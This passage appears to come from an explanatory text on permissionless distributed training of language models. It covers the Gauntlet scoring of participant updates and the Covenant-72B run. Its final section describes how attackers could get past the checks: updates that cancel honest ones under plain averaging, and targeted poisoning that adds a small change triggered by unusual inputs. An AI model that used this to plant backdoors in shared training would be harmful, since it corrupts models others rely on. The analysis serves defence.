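Even with honest workers, local steps and compression limit each other. With K = 15 local steps, keeping 3.12% of the entries gave the lowest loss. At K = 100, keeping 25% was best, with a loss of 2.82, and keeping only 0.78% added three times as much loss as it did at K = 15. Sarfi and colleagues explain that more local steps draw on more data, so the useful part of the update covers more parameters. At these best densities, both settings sent about the same number of entries per training step, so communicating less often saved little traffic.

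### Gauntlet: scoring strangers' updates

The organizers of an open training run don't control the machines or know who owns them. Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed for this setting, pays participants in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates are. A *validator* downloads the updates and scores them in several ways:

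- **Basic checks.** The update must arrive within a set time window and have the right format. Participants also send two values from each part of their model, so that the validator can detect a model that is more than about three updates out of step. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75.
- **Loss score.** The validator measures the loss on random data before and after applying the update on its own. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks the participants it tested and keeps a long-run rating, as in competitive games.
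- **Assigned data.** Each participant must train on its own share of the data. The validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on that share than on random data. A participant who copies somebody else's update should show no such advantage.

The final score is the long-run rating multiplied by a running record of the assigned-data test. Rewards grow with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score, to discourage people from splitting their computers among many identities. If score were proportional to computing power and the lowest score were 0, one participant with a score of 10 would earn ten times as much as ten participants with a score of 1 each combined.

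Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds, averaging the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants. This run used compression with error feedback but communicated at every step. On three benchmarks, the model scored within half a percentage point of one trained with AdamW. In separate simulations, the rating rose for an honest participant that processed twice as much data and fell for another honest participant that was three rounds behind.

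An earlier version of Gauntlet let the participants' models drift apart. Lidin and colleagues gave this up because the validator couldn't determine whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the models. They consider a single shared model critical for comparing contributions, so Gauntlet now ignores late updates.

### The Covenant-72B run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines SparseLoCo and Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, took 30 local steps per round and kept 64 of every 4,096 entries of its update. Each kept entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so messages are 146 times smaller than full 32-bit ones. Uploading once every 30 steps instead of every step brings the total reduction to about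 4,400 times.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates per round and the validator selected 16.9, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed during the run. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of two models trained in data centres.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65 billion parameters) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
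| ARC-Challenge, school science | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so this comparison shows that the method works at this size but doesn't show that it can produce a leading model. LLaMA-2 was also trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication per round, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. The communication time and download speed are inconsistent, because one message is about 2 gigabytes and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. At 500 mega*bytes* per second it would take about 75 seconds, so the unit may be a mistake.

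### What the checks can miss

Neither Gauntlet nor Covenant-72B has a proof that bounds the damage attackers can do. According to the Gauntlet paper, the scoring may still miss a malicious participant, and one bad update may do damage before the participant's score falls. The validator also runs its loss test on only a few participants at a time, five per round in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. At that rate, each of 24 participants would avoid the test in 79% of rounds and have about a 10% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row.

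To reduce the second risk, both runs rescaled the updates so that a very long one couldn't dominate. Covenant-72B used the median length as the reference. Lidin and colleagues report that rescaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants in the earlier run, but they give no figures.

Rescaling limits an attacker's influence, but the plain average is still not a robust aggregator. Suppose 14 honest participants send the same update and 3 attackers send its reverse at the same length. The average is 65% of the honest update, whereas a median would return it exactly. In practice, honest updates contain different entries, because each participant keeps only 1.6% of them. An attacker can put the full length of its update into a few parameters that few others are changing.

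The loss test is similar to the one in Zeno and has the same weakness against targeted poisoning. A participant could train honestly on its assigned data and add a small change that affects only unusual inputs. The update would still lower the loss on ordinary text, so its sender would get a good score. Neither report describes a test with deliberate attackers, so the benchmark results don't show whether the checks would stop this attack.

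Participants also have to trust the validators. Several of them score the updates, and each can lose a deposit of tokens if it cheats. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest deposit supplied both the official copies of the model and the list of participants whose updates counted.
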